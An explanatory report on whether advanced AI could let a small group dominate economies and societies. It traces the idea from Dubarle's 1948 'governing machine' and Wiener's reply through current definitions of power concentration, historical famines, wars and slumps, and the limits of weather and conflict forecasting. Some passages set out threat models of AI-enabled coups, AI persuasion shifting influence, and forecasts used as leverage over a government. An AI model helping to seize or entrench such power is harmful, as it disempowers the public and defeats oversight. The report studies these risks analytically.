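# Whether advanced AI could give a small group decisive control over economic and social forces

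## What the question is and how it was first put

One question in artificial intelligence (AI) governance, the field that studies how societies should manage AI, is whether advanced AI could give a small group decisive control over economic and social forces. For most of history, people could not predict or direct the climates, wars and economic swings they lived under. Some researchers now ask whether AI systems that model such processes could let a few people direct them, and so rule everyone else. A French friar described a version of this idea in a newspaper in December 1948, before AI was a field and when almost no computers existed.

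### Dubarle's governing machine

Dominique Dubarle (1907–1987) was a Dominican trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' short biographical page *DUBARLE Dominique*. On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* published his review of *Cybernetics*, a book by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cybernetics was Wiener's name for the science of control and communication in animals and machines. In *La machine à gouverner*, the historian Triclot (2010) counts the review, published less than ten weeks after the book, among the first reactions to it in the general press. He also points out that hardly any true computers were running anywhere at the time, so Dubarle was extrapolating a long way.

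Dubarle extrapolated mainly from two devices. An anti-aircraft predictor, already in service, used an aircraft's type and its path so far to compute where it would most probably be a little later, allowing for the pilot's knowledge that he was under fire. A chess machine, which engineers could at least conceive, would defeat any plan that rested on only four or five moves of foresight. He took the predictor as evidence that a machine can forecast what people will probably do, and the chess machine as evidence that one can find the best decision, at least within limits. The two combined and scaled up to a whole country become what he called the *machine à gouverner*, the governing machine.

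The machine first collects information, for instance on production and markets. It then computes how the situation will most probably develop, using that information and the average psychology of the people involved. Dubarle thought the attempt was reasonable because economic life and shifts in public opinion showed enough statistical regularity. The machine's answers are probabilities, because human affairs do not allow exact results, and the state acts on them. Dubarle saw government as a very large game of the kind studied by the mathematician John von Neumann, whose theory of games covers how players should choose when each one's result depends on what the others do. A state with the machine would be the best-informed player in every part of the game and the only one able to coordinate all the separate decisions. Everyone else would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation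 with the plan.

Dubarle stressed that the state could bring this about just by playing the game, without outside violence. He gave no example, but one might be a manufacturer who refuses to follow the plan. If the state has already computed what he will probably do next, it can shift orders, credit and prices until his refusal bankrupts him.

Wiener later translated part of the review, but his English obscures an important phrase. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by a French group hostile to digital technology, reprints the original. There, the machine computes from average psychology and from the "mesures qu'il est possible de prendre", which most naturally means the steps someone could take at a given moment. Wiener translates this as "quantities which it is possible to measure". His wording describes a machine that only observes, while the French describes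 one that also works out what would follow from each available policy and is therefore a tool for steering. Triclot also reads the article as the French wording suggests, and in his summary the model includes the effects of the government's own policies.

Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. One obstacle was the volume of information. A worse one was that people react to results as they come in, and so change the rules during play. He thought forecasts would hold steady only if most players stayed unaware of the game or agreed to defer to a few leaders. His two devices are also weaker evidence than he suggested, because the predictor dealt with one pilot and chess has fixed rules, whereas he described government as a game with many players and incomplete rules. By September 1950 he saw the matter as noticeably less pressing. Triclot quotes him writing in the journal *Esprit* that the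 resources for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, brought the argument to general readers. The quotation below is from the second edition of 1954, which Steve Heims, in his introduction to a 1989 reprint, finds less blunt than the first. Wiener thought the real danger of Dubarle's machine was that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use it to increase their control over the rest of humanity, since the machine was far too crude to take over by itself. He saw a related danger that, even without the machine, leaders might govern through political techniques so narrow, and so indifferent to what people are capable of, that a machine could have devised them.

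In his reply, Wiener shifted the question from the state, which Dubarle had written about, to whoever holds the machine. That could be a faction inside a state or a group with no public office.

He thought a weakness of the machine protected people. It "cannot yet take into account the vast range of probability" in human life, and it could dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had almost vanished. People could lose this protection if somebody built a better machine, a possibility he left open by writing "yet". They could also lose it by becoming more alike and so easier to predict, in which case even a mediocre machine might be enough to dominate them.

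Wiener was not very reassured. In 1947 he had written of "a very slight hope" that a better understanding of society might outweigh what the new science was contributing to the concentration of power. In the 1954 text he argued that a sort of governing machine already operated on both sides of the Cold War. He meant groups of policy-makers who applied game theory mechanically, with no single computer in charge. In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, he judged that the social dangers he had warned of had "risen well above the horizon".

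### What the machines are now

If Wiener was right about where the protection lay, whether it still holds depends largely on what machines can do today. Current AI systems get their abilities from training, in which a program adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the system's outputs fit a huge body of examples. Researchers call the result a model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so which models count as frontier changes as the technology improves.

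By autumn 2026 such models had become good at persuasion, which bears directly on Dubarle's interest in public opinion. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, cites a UK government study which found that AI models were more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert canvassers. The post treats this as a sign that influence over beliefs could pass from people to whoever runs the models. The worry is fair, but persuading someone in a chat is still some way from steering the opinion of a whole country, because citizens also talk to each other.

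Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It does not yet exist, and experts disagree widely about when it might arrive. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey of researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same researchers gave 2116 when asked when machines would have automated all occupations. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap between the answers is a reason to treat both dates with caution.

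### Terms, and how current writers define the danger

In this report, a force is a large-scale process that shapes people's lives and that no single person directs, such as climate, war or the business cycle. A lever is something a controller can change to influence a force, such as a price, a budget, a news feed or an army. When a central bank raises its interest rate, it uses a lever on the business cycle, but it does not rule the country, because laws and elected governments limit what it can do with that lever. A small group is anything from one person to a few dozen people who can decide together.

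Decisive control is the ability to settle the main outcomes for a society over the resistance of everyone outside the group, and to keep that ability. The part about resistance comes from the sociologist Max Weber, whose idea Stead and Hobbs adapt in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*: an actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. The LessWrong post also distinguishes power to produce an effect from power over a person, which means getting that person to do something he or she does not want to do. Moving the climate or the business cycle is power to produce an effect, so the claim that AI could give a small group decisive control depends on showing how that becomes power over people.

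*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) grants that a government can strengthen its control at its people's expense, but points out that several parties can also lose control at once. If AI left most people with less say over the economy, this would not show that a small group had gained the influence they lost.

Current definitions of the danger overlap considerably but differ in important ways. Stead and Hobbs mean a scenario in which AI enables one actor, or a small group, to severely disempower a majority of people in a way that becomes entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The 80,000 Hours guide describes a small number of people with the power to make all the important decisions about the future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses the loosest definition of the three. Its corresponding category covers any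 AI-driven concentration of power and resources within "certain entities or groups" that leads to unequal benefits. Three large companies selling data to a government for surveillance would qualify. That is a real concern, but elections, courts and rival companies could all continue to work.

Stead and Hobbs count actors, which may be companies or countries, so a country of several hundred million people that dominated all the others could fit their definition. The 80,000 Hours guide instead counts individual people. On this view, a country or company that became richer than the rest of the world combined would put all important decisions in a few hands only if it was already highly centralised or if a few people later seized it. Capturing a single institution would not be enough, since no institution today, including the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions.

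Stead and Hobbs list economic, political, military and epistemic power (control over what people know and believe). The LessWrong post uses nearly the same four, taken from the sociologist Michael Mann, and argues that the others tend to turn into political power eventually. The 80,000 Hours guide bases its test on decisions and is less concerned with the kind of power behind them. All three accounts are about power over people and institutions, however a group gets it, and none requires control of a natural force such as the climate.

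The least clear point is whether anyone has to intend the outcome. Stead and Hobbs say that an actor has to exercise its power in a way that disempowers others, which sounds deliberate, but one of their examples, the large-scale loss of income from work, could happen without anyone intending it. The 80,000 Hours guide explicitly includes both deliberate seizures of power and economic drift. It excludes cases where AI systems themselves end up with the power, which it treats as a separate problem. The LessWrong post goes furthest towards drift, arguing that automation alone would shift power from workers to owners of capital, even if no single leader pulled ahead.

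### What the claim needs

Going from forecasting to ruling takes several steps, though Dubarle's machine makes it look like one. Each step could fail for its own reasons.

1. The group has to predict the force, with forecasts that stay useful for longer than it takes to act on them.
2. It has to cope with people who react to the prediction. Investors, voters and generals who learn of a forecast, or guess at it, may do something else.
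3. It needs levers strong enough to move the force in the direction it wants. A perfect forecast of a drought does not produce rain.
4. It has to keep its advantage from rivals. A competitor with an equally good machine can anticipate the group's moves and counter them, much as Wiener thought the two sides in the Cold War were already trying to do.
5. It has to hold power without other people's cooperation. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. AI that did their jobs could remove that check, for instance in an AI-enabled coup, where a few people use AI systems to seize a state.

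*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might lead to catastrophe, gives a good reason for examining the claim in this way. Concentrated power does not by itself show that people will be permanently disempowered. Anyone who predicts that outcome also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. They cannot simply assume this failure, because courts, elections, strikes and rival states have ended many concentrations of power.

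The five steps are probably not independent, so the probability of the whole claim may differ from the 3 per cent or so that five independent steps with even chances would give. A group with sole use of a superintelligence would presumably forecast better, persuade better, find more powerful means of influence and need fewer helpers. The usual explanation of how one group might get so far ahead is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid and self-reinforcing progress once AI systems do the research that improves AI. Whether the steps succeed or fail together therefore depends heavily on how large a lead in AI can grow.

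A group might also come to rule without forecasting very well. The 80,000 Hours guide includes an invented story about an AI company, Apex, whose systems provide the analysis for a powerful government council. The president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants. The council's economic models predict collapse if he does, and the proposal goes no further. Nobody in the story can check the prediction, but its accuracy hardly matters for Apex's purposes, because the people with the authority to decide have come to rely on the company's forecasts.

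## How climate, war and markets ruled people who could not foresee them

In the story about Apex, the council gives way because it has no forecast of its own to set against the company's. People facing droughts, wars and slumps were usually worse off, because nobody had a reliable forecast. They also lacked the means to change these forces or soften their effects, and an organisation able to use whatever means did exist. One of these other problems often did more damage than the missing forecast, but a machine that predicts well directly supplies only the forecast.

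### The famines of 1876–78

From 1875 to 1878 the rains failed across much of the tropics and northern China. *Climate and the Global Famine of 1876–78* (Singh, Seager and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs the drought from rain gauges and tree rings. India's summer monsoon of 1877 was the weakest on record. Across the Asian monsoon region, the drought that year was the most severe in about 800 years, and 48 per cent of the area was abnormally dry. The paper attributes the drought to natural variability in three oceans. The tropical Pacific stayed cool for seven years and then shifted to a record El Niño, a warming that recurs every few years and tends to weaken the monsoon. Unusual conditions in the Indian Ocean and the North Atlantic made the drought worse and longer.

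Nobody at the time could have predicted the drought. Articles in *Nature* in 1877 and 1878 attributed it to weak sunspot activity. Forecasters can now usually predict an El Niño some months ahead, but even such a forecast would not have warned of the start of this drought, because the rains in southern India began to fail in late 1875 and the El Niño developed only in 1877.

Estimates of the deaths vary widely. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025), a table of famines since 1870, lists 6.1 million in India, 9.4 million in China and half a million in Brazil, or 16 million together. Davis's *The Origins of the Third World* (2002) gives 5.5 to 12 million for India alone. Singh and colleagues put the worldwide toll above 50 million. That is probably too high, because Davis, a co-author, had earlier given 50 million as an upper figure for three waves of famine over the rest of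 the century.

Governments could not make it rain, but they could move grain, hold down its price and postpone taxes, and the administration in India was able to do all three. Davis describes how the viceroy, Lord Lytton, forbade his officials to interfere with food prices, believing that high prices would draw in imports and make people eat less. Lytton also opposed the governor of Madras, who wanted to stockpile grain, and refused to delay the land tax in the North Western Provinces. Meanwhile, merchants shipped a record 6.4 million hundredweight of wheat to Europe in 1877–78. That is about 325,000 tonnes, roughly enough to give 1.8 million people half a kilogram a day for a year. Keeping it in India would have saved many lives but would not have fed everyone at risk, so the exports can explain only some of the deaths.

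The telegraph and the railways did not help much either. The telegraph spread price rises to a thousand towns at once, whatever the local supply, and merchants used the new railways to take grain out of drought districts and hoard it in central depots. In the worst-hit parts of Bombay and Madras, the population fell by 23 per cent in districts with railways and 21 per cent in districts without them. The difference is too small to show that railways made the famine worse, but it does not support the British belief that they would prevent famine.

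China mainly lacked an organisation able to act. In the eighteenth century the Qing dynasty kept about 48 million shih of grain in public granaries (a shih is about 80 kilograms), and its relief policies kept deaths from extreme weather far lower than they later became. By 1876, after decades of civil war, foreign attack and shrinking revenue, probably less than 10 million shih remained. The Grand Canal, which had carried rice north, was unnavigable for hundreds of miles. In many famine counties, the first small shipments of silver or grain arrived a year or more late.

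The economist Amartya Sen argued that people can starve when food exists because what they own or earn no longer buys enough of it. He called this a failure of entitlements. Suppose a farm labourer's wages normally buy four kilograms of grain a day. If drought halves the work available and the price of grain triples, he can buy only two-thirds of a kilogram, even if the country's total stock has hardly changed. Sen's main example was Bengal in 1943, where he calculated that the food supply was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years. The World Peace Foundation counts 3 million deaths there and lists floods, wartime requisitioning and failed relief among the causes.

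Davis discusses several critics of Sen's account. David Arnold, an environmental historian, warned against playing down nature's role too much, which is a fair point about 1877, when the drought was extreme. Amrita Rangasami objected that describing the victims leaves out the people who benefit, because famine also moves wealth from one part of a community to another. In northern India, landholders, moneylenders and grain merchants took the profits of the export trade while the growers went hungry. They could profit without foreseeing the drought, as long as they held grain when it came.

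### July 1914

The European great powers kept the peace among themselves for over four decades before 1914, and Mulligan (2026), in *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*, argues that historians have to explain this as well as the outbreak of war. The long peace also helps to explain why the war came as a surprise, since anyone who had predicted every year that the great powers would not fight each other would have been right more than forty times in a row.

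Before 1914, people knew roughly what a major European war would do to financial markets, but not when it would come. *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (Ferguson, 2005) reports a wide belief that the effects would be drastic. *The Economist* thought this obvious. According to *The Great Financial Crisis of 1914*, an article published by the London bullion market's trade association (LBMA), markets stayed calm after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo on 28 June because diplomats had defused a Balkan crisis in each of the three previous summers. The calm ended overnight when Austria-Hungary issued its ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July. Investors across Europe rushed to sell and withdraw credit, and on 31 July the London Stock Exchange closed for the first time in its 117 years.

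Investors had about a week's warning of the First World War. Ferguson (2006) concludes that it came to them as "a bolt from the blue", which he finds hard to explain. He suggests that national bond markets had grown more separate, but grants that this cannot explain why London was so slow to react. Foresight would also have been profitable only if it came early, since an investor could have sold everything at good prices in June but had nowhere to sell by 31 July 1914.

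A few dozen people knew more than investors did. Ministers and generals in Vienna had decided in early July to confront Serbia, and the German government had promised to back them. They could forecast events to some extent because they knew their own plans, but this did not give them control over the outcome. Many of them hoped for a short war limited to the Balkans, but the war that followed killed about nine million soldiers.

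In July 1914, each government could widen the crisis by mobilising its army, but none could end it alone. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II called off Russia's general mobilisation after a telegram from the German emperor. He ordered it again the next day because his advisers insisted that a partial mobilisation would leave Russia exposed. No organisation had authority over all the governments. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed a conference of four powers, but Germany declined. According to a review in the London Review of Books, few states had plans for an economic crisis, and no international mechanism existed to stop one from spreading.

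The war also harmed people through their food supply, much as Sen would have expected. The World Peace Foundation lists six cases of mass starvation tied to it, with about 3.5 million deaths in total. It lists the blockade as the only cause of the 763,000 deaths in Germany. A blockade is also a means of control. The states that imposed it meant to cut off supplies, but the people who went hungry had no more control over it than Indian labourers had over the monsoon.

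### The slump after 1929

By the 1920s, economic forecasting was already a business, with professionals whose job was to predict slumps. In mid-October 1929, Irving Fisher, a Yale professor and one of the leading economists of his time, said that share prices had reached what looked like a permanently high plateau. The market crashed within two weeks. By the summer of 1932, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares had lost almost 90 per cent of its value, and in 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. Fisher had invested heavily based on his own opinion, and he lost his fortune.

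The Harvard Economic Society, which sold forecasts to businesses, tracked separate curves for speculation, business activity and money, and looked for the order in which they usually changed direction. In November 1929 it told subscribers that a severe depression was outside the range of probability. Through 1930 it kept expecting a recovery.

*Forecasting the Depression* (1988), by Kathryn Dominguez, Ray Fair and Matthew Shapiro, tested whether poor methods, or wishful thinking by people with money in the market, explained why Fisher and the Harvard group failed to predict the Depression. It applied modern statistical techniques to the data they could have used, along with further historical series. These techniques did not predict the Depression either. This is fairly strong evidence that the figures collected at the time did not contain the necessary information, though it cannot rule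 out that other figures would have done better.

The failure to forecast the Depression may not have mattered most, because the slump took more than three years to reach the bottom and everyone could see it happening. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963) that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could have stopped the banking panics from shrinking the money supply by about a third. The unemployed needed lower interest rates, but in October 1931 the Federal Reserve raised its main lending rate in New York from 1.5 to 3.5 per cent to protect the gold standard, the rule under which countries exchanged their currencies for gold at a fixed price. The rule restricted each central bank for the sake of the others, and a conference of governments in London in 1933 failed to agree on a replacement. Economists still argue about how much of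 the Depression better monetary policy would have prevented, but few now doubt that policy made it worse.

A good forecast would have helped in all three cases, but by itself it would not have saved most of the people who suffered. Lytton knew that people were starving, and the Federal Reserve knew that banks were failing. A forecast is most useful to someone who already has the power to act on it and is willing to do so, and that person may not have the public's interests in mind.

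### Who gained when someone did foresee

Two old stories each describe someone who foresaw an economic event and profited from it. Historians cannot confirm either story, so the two only illustrate here how foresight could turn into wealth or power.

People mocked Thales of Miletus, a Greek philosopher of the sixth century BC, for being poor and said his poverty showed that philosophy was useless. In *Politics*, Aristotle writes that Thales predicted from his knowledge of the stars, while it was still winter, that the next olive harvest would be very large. He used the little money he had to put down deposits on all the olive presses in Miletus and on the island of Chios. Aristotle says the rent was low because nobody bid against Thales. When the harvest came and everyone needed a press at once, Thales hired them out on his own terms and made a great deal of money. Aristotle suspected that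 people credited Thales with the scheme only because he had a reputation for wisdom.

Thales's forecast produced no extra olives or presses. It let him take part of what the growers and press owners would otherwise have earned. The economist Hirshleifer (1971) generalised this by separating discovery, which uncovers something that would otherwise stay hidden, from foreknowledge, which is early information about something everyone will eventually learn. Foreknowledge can be very valuable to one person, who can buy before prices change. But if the whole community learns it at the same moment, prices adjust at once and nobody can buy cheaply from anyone else. In Hirshleifer's basic model, such a community should pay nothing for the forecast.

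That conclusion holds only where people can do nothing with a forecast except trade. If the olive growers had known in winter, they might have built more presses, and then everyone could have gained. Real markets mix both cases, and economists have not settled how the two balance. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) note that technology has made market information much cheaper. They describe the welfare effects of proposed responses, from subsidies for gathering information to taxes on trading, as largely unexplored.

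In the story of Joseph, in the Book of Genesis, a forecast saves lives but also leads people to lose their land. Pharaoh dreams of seven fat cows and seven thin ones. Joseph, a Hebrew prisoner, interprets this as seven years of good harvests followed by seven of famine, and advises Pharaoh to collect a fifth of the crop during the good years. Pharaoh puts him in charge. When the famine comes, the Egyptians buy grain from the royal stores until their money runs out. They then trade their livestock for food, and finally their land and labour for food and seed. Pharaoh ends up owning all the land except the priests'. The farmers thank Joseph for saving their lives, and from then on they owe Pharaoh a fifth of every harvest.

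Unlike Thales's scheme, this one increased the amount of food available when people needed it, so the forecast was valuable to the whole country. The farmers still lost nearly everything, because the king held the grain, much of which they had grown themselves, and set the terms for releasing it. In the story, the court hears the forecast but no farmer does, and a farmer who had heard it could have stored grain himself. The Qing granaries also saved grain in good years for bad ones, and at their best they kept people alive without taking their land. The difference was due to who controlled the stock and the terms on which they released it.

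The two stories share four conditions. First, one buyer can get nearly all of an asset that others cannot quickly replace. Second, those others will eventually need it too badly to wait. Third, the forecast is private, or at least the people who will need the asset do not act on it. Fourth, the forecaster or his patron has capital, which is a small sum of money for Thales and a whole administration for Pharaoh. The scheme fails if any of these is missing. Two philosophers who had both read the stars that winter would have bid up the rent on the presses, and if olives kept for years, the growers could have waited for a better price.

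The forecast is perhaps the easiest of the four to do without. Aristotle follows the Thales story with one about a man in Sicily who bought up all the iron from the mines. The man had foreseen nothing in particular, but when merchants came to buy, he was the only seller, and he made a profit of 200 per cent. Dionysius, the ruler of Syracuse, let him keep the money but expelled him from the city, because he saw this way of making money as a threat to his own interests. The man's monopoly gave him nothing like decisive control, since a ruler with soldiers could quickly end it.

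Pharaoh was already king, with no ruler like Dionysius above him, and the forecast let him add ownership of the land to his authority. This makes Joseph's story the closer of the two to the modern worry, but also a weaker precedent than it first appears, because it describes how a ruler might deepen his control, not how an outsider with a good forecast might become a ruler. Aristotle thought statesmen should know about such devices because states so often need money, so the story would probably not have surprised him.

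### When the forecast was public

In October 1859 a storm wrecked the steamship *Royal Charter* on the coast of Wales and killed about 460 people, according to the Met Office's *The storm that shaped the Shipping Forecast*. Aberystwyth University's *Royal Charter storm of 1859* recounts that Vice-Admiral Robert FitzRoy showed the storm could have been predicted. FitzRoy ran the small department that later became the Met Office, Britain's weather service, and the government let him set up a warning system. By December 1860 he had 13 weather stations in the British Isles connected by telegraph and received data from five more in France. When the reports pointed to a gale, his office telegraphed the harbours in its path, and people there hoisted cones and drums on a mast where crews could see them.

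The first warning went out in February 1861, and accounts of it conflict. In the Met Office's version, sailors on the Tyne ignored the signal and many of them died, after which people paid attention. Guinness World Records' *First regular weather forecast* states that the worst-hit stretch of coast, from Newcastle to Whitby, was not yet part of the system. If so, those sailors had no warning to ignore. In both accounts, the forecast was right.

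FitzRoy's storm warnings became popular. In December 1866, after his death and a critical official report, the government cut the service back, but public pressure and questions in Parliament forced it to restore the warnings, according to the Met Office. Egypt's farmers had no way to make similar demands of Joseph.

Most of the conditions that made Thales rich did not apply to storm warnings. Everyone in the harbour got the information at the same time. A captain needed no capital to use it, because he could stay in port, and one ship taking shelter seldom prevented another from doing the same. The storm also took the same course whether or not anybody believed the forecast. A private buyer of early news about a gale could still have profited, as an insurer might by refusing cover to ships about to sail, but publishing the warning removed most of that advantage.

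Publishing forecasts is less effective against famine. Modern early-warning services publicly warned of a severe food crisis in Somalia for months before the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011. The World Peace Foundation counts 258,000 deaths there in 2011–12 and attributes them to drought, war, economic crisis and a failure of relief. A forecast alone could not save herders whose animals had died. They needed food or money from outside, and most of the aid came only after the declaration. In the south, an armed group that controlled much of the territory had also banned many aid agencies.

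## How far weather, war and economies can be predicted

The warnings about Somalia came months before the famine, while FitzRoy's signals gave a harbour perhaps a day's notice of a gale. The forecast horizon, meaning how far ahead a forecast still beats a simple guess from past averages, also varies greatly between weather, war and the economy. A group that wanted to steer one of these forces would need a horizon longer than the time its actions take to work. Weather is the best place to start, because forecasters can check their forecasts against the outcome every day and have a theory of why those forecasts eventually fail.

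### How a learned weather model works

Since the 1950s, weather services have measured the atmosphere and used computers to solve the physical equations for how it will change. Developers train a learned weather model on decades of past weather so that it can predict the atmosphere's state a few hours ahead from its current state, without solving those equations.

GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere six hours apart and produces a third for six hours after that. Each snapshot lists temperature, wind, humidity and a few other quantities at 13 heights above every point of a grid. The model then uses its own output as its newest input and repeats the step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the general rule as

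x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

where x is the state of the atmosphere, Δt is a step of usually 6 to 24 hours, and N is the trained model.

Learned models still depend on physics. They train on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made from old observations and a physics-based model. Most of them also start each forecast from a physics-based system's estimate of current conditions. Their great advantage is that they run faster and use far less energy. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, runs both kinds of system. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) reports that ECMWF's learned system is ten times faster than its physics-based one and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

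### Learned models against physics-based ones

ECMWF's physics-based system is the usual standard of comparison. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the learned system's errors are 5 to 15 per cent lower for most variables up to 15 days ahead. For rain, this gives up to a day of extra warning, a large gain given that physics-based forecasts took about ten years to add each extra day. The learned system also predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better but tends to underestimate their strength.

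Unprecedented weather is a harder test, since a model that learns from the past might fail on something that has never happened. Earlier in 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that three learned models underestimated how often temperatures and winds would break records, and by how much. But each of those models produced a single forecast, and their developers had trained them to keep the average error small, which a model does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees and the record is 40, such a model will forecast 39, which is below the record even though there is an even chance of breaking it.

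Weather services run a model dozens of times with small variations, called an ensemble, and count how many runs produce each outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of record temperatures were higher than any run in the physics-based ensemble had forecast, against 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2, one of the learned ensembles. A standard statistical correction closed this gap, but not the gap on stricter scores that also penalise false alarms.

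*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned ensembles on the same year. They also predicted record heat and cold better than the physics-based ensemble at almost every range from two to ten days, but their advantage for wind faded as the records became more extreme and the forecasts longer. Kocsis and Baran compared ECMWF's physics-based and learned ensembles at more than 9,000 weather stations between July and November 2025, and found that the physics-based one predicted surface wind substantially better at every range. Statistical correction removed much of the difference. ECMWF has since upgraded its learned forecasts to a second version, so this result may be out of date.

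The choice of score explains some of the disagreement. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that ECMWF's main physics-based forecast predicts records much more often than learned models do. The physics-based forecast therefore tends to score better if the test covers only days when a record occurred, and worse if the test penalizes false alarms more than misses.

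A forecast can also have a low average error and still be vague. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) collected ten-day forecasts for 2024 from 11 institutions. Beyond day seven, the learned model from China's weather service had the lowest temperature errors, but only because it smoothed away the detail it could not predict. The missing detail would hardly matter to a farmer who wants to know whether next week will be warm, but it would matter to someone preparing for the peak of a storm.

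### Why weather forecasts fail after a week or two

The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that a small error in the starting state grows until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every τ days, an initial error δ becomes δ·2^(t/τ) after t days. The forecast remains useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest one the user can tolerate. The time available is therefore

T = τ·log2(Δ/δ)

Suppose that the error doubles every two days (τ = 2 days), that the starting temperatures are wrong by 0.1 degrees, and that the user can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees. The error can double five times before it is too large, so the forecast lasts ten days. Measuring the starting temperatures ten times more accurately allows another 3.3 doublings, so each tenfold improvement adds about 6.6 days. Extending the forecast from ten days to thirty would require measurements about a thousand times more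 accurate.

The formula alone sets no final limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere does set such a limit, because errors in small features double much faster than errors in large ones. Finer instruments reveal smaller features, so each improvement extends forecasts by less than the one before.

Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features half the size of the largest weather patterns to those patterns themselves, and that this time shrinks by 37 per cent with each halving of size, as in a standard theory of turbulence. Even an infinitely small error would then reach the largest patterns in 5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + … = 5/(1 − 0.63) days, or about 13.5. Lorenz himself estimated that such an error would take about an hour to reach individual clouds, a few days to reach ordinary weather systems and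 a few weeks to reach the largest patterns.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who used an early model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz's model left out several important processes, as he later acknowledged. More recent experiments put the limit between 15 and a little over 20 days, depending on the region.

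Vonich and Hakim then tested the limit with GraphCast. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran the model forward, compared the forecast with the weather that followed, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They made those changes and repeated the process with progressively longer forecasts. The error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In 61 of the cases, they tuned the starting state using 32-day forecasts. These forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and showed detectable skill until day 33.

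Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because finding the right starting state required knowing the weather of the following weeks. The changes to the starting state may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, the error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they adjusted the model instead of the starting state and got similar improvements. A better fit in hindsight therefore does not show whether the measurements or the model had been wrong.

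GraphCast may also make the atmosphere seem more predictable than it is. In detailed physics-based models, tiny disturbances grow very rapidly at first, much as Lorenz expected. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found no such growth in typical machine-learning models and attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast features. A version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward one hour at a time behaved more like a physics-based model than the 24-hour version did, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version.

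Vonich and Hakim would reply that their tuned forecasts followed the real weather of 2020, which suggests that the largest patterns are predictable for at least a month. This weakens the case for a fixed two-week limit, but it does not yet help forecasters, who have to choose the starting state before the weather happens.

### Weather and climate

A weather forecast depends on the exact state of the atmosphere today, whereas a climate projection estimates averages over many years, which depend mostly on outside conditions such as sunlight and greenhouse gases. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July 2050, but anyone can predict that July will be warmer there than January, because the height of the sun largely determines the difference.

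Chaos is therefore much less of an obstacle to projecting climate. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature that scientists had made between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after the team corrected for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other outside influences. So several of the failures came from wrong assumptions about emissions, which depend on what people decide.

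Seasonal forecasts lie between weather forecasts and climate projections and are less reliable than either. ECMWF says their skill was modest in 2025, partly because there was no strong El Niño or La Niña, its cold counterpart, to make the coming months more predictable. Learned models may not help as much with climate as they have with weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that the models' training data leave out fast, small-scale processes that matter over decades. They also warn that simplified models with missing variables have failed to reproduce how a system responds to a change in outside conditions.

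### Armed conflict

Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), the best-known public system for forecasting war. Every month it forecasts how many people will die in fighting up to three years ahead, both for whole countries and for grid squares about 55 kilometres wide. Its models learn from the history of violence in and around each place and from data on factors such as population, wealth and political institutions. The researchers combine the models' forecasts.

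VIEWS also invites other teams to compete. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) describes a recent challenge in which teams had to forecast battle deaths in each country for every month from July 2024 to June 2025, and to state how uncertain they were. This was a much stricter test than explaining past wars, because teams submitted their forecasts by the end of June 2024 and could not adjust their models after seeing the results.

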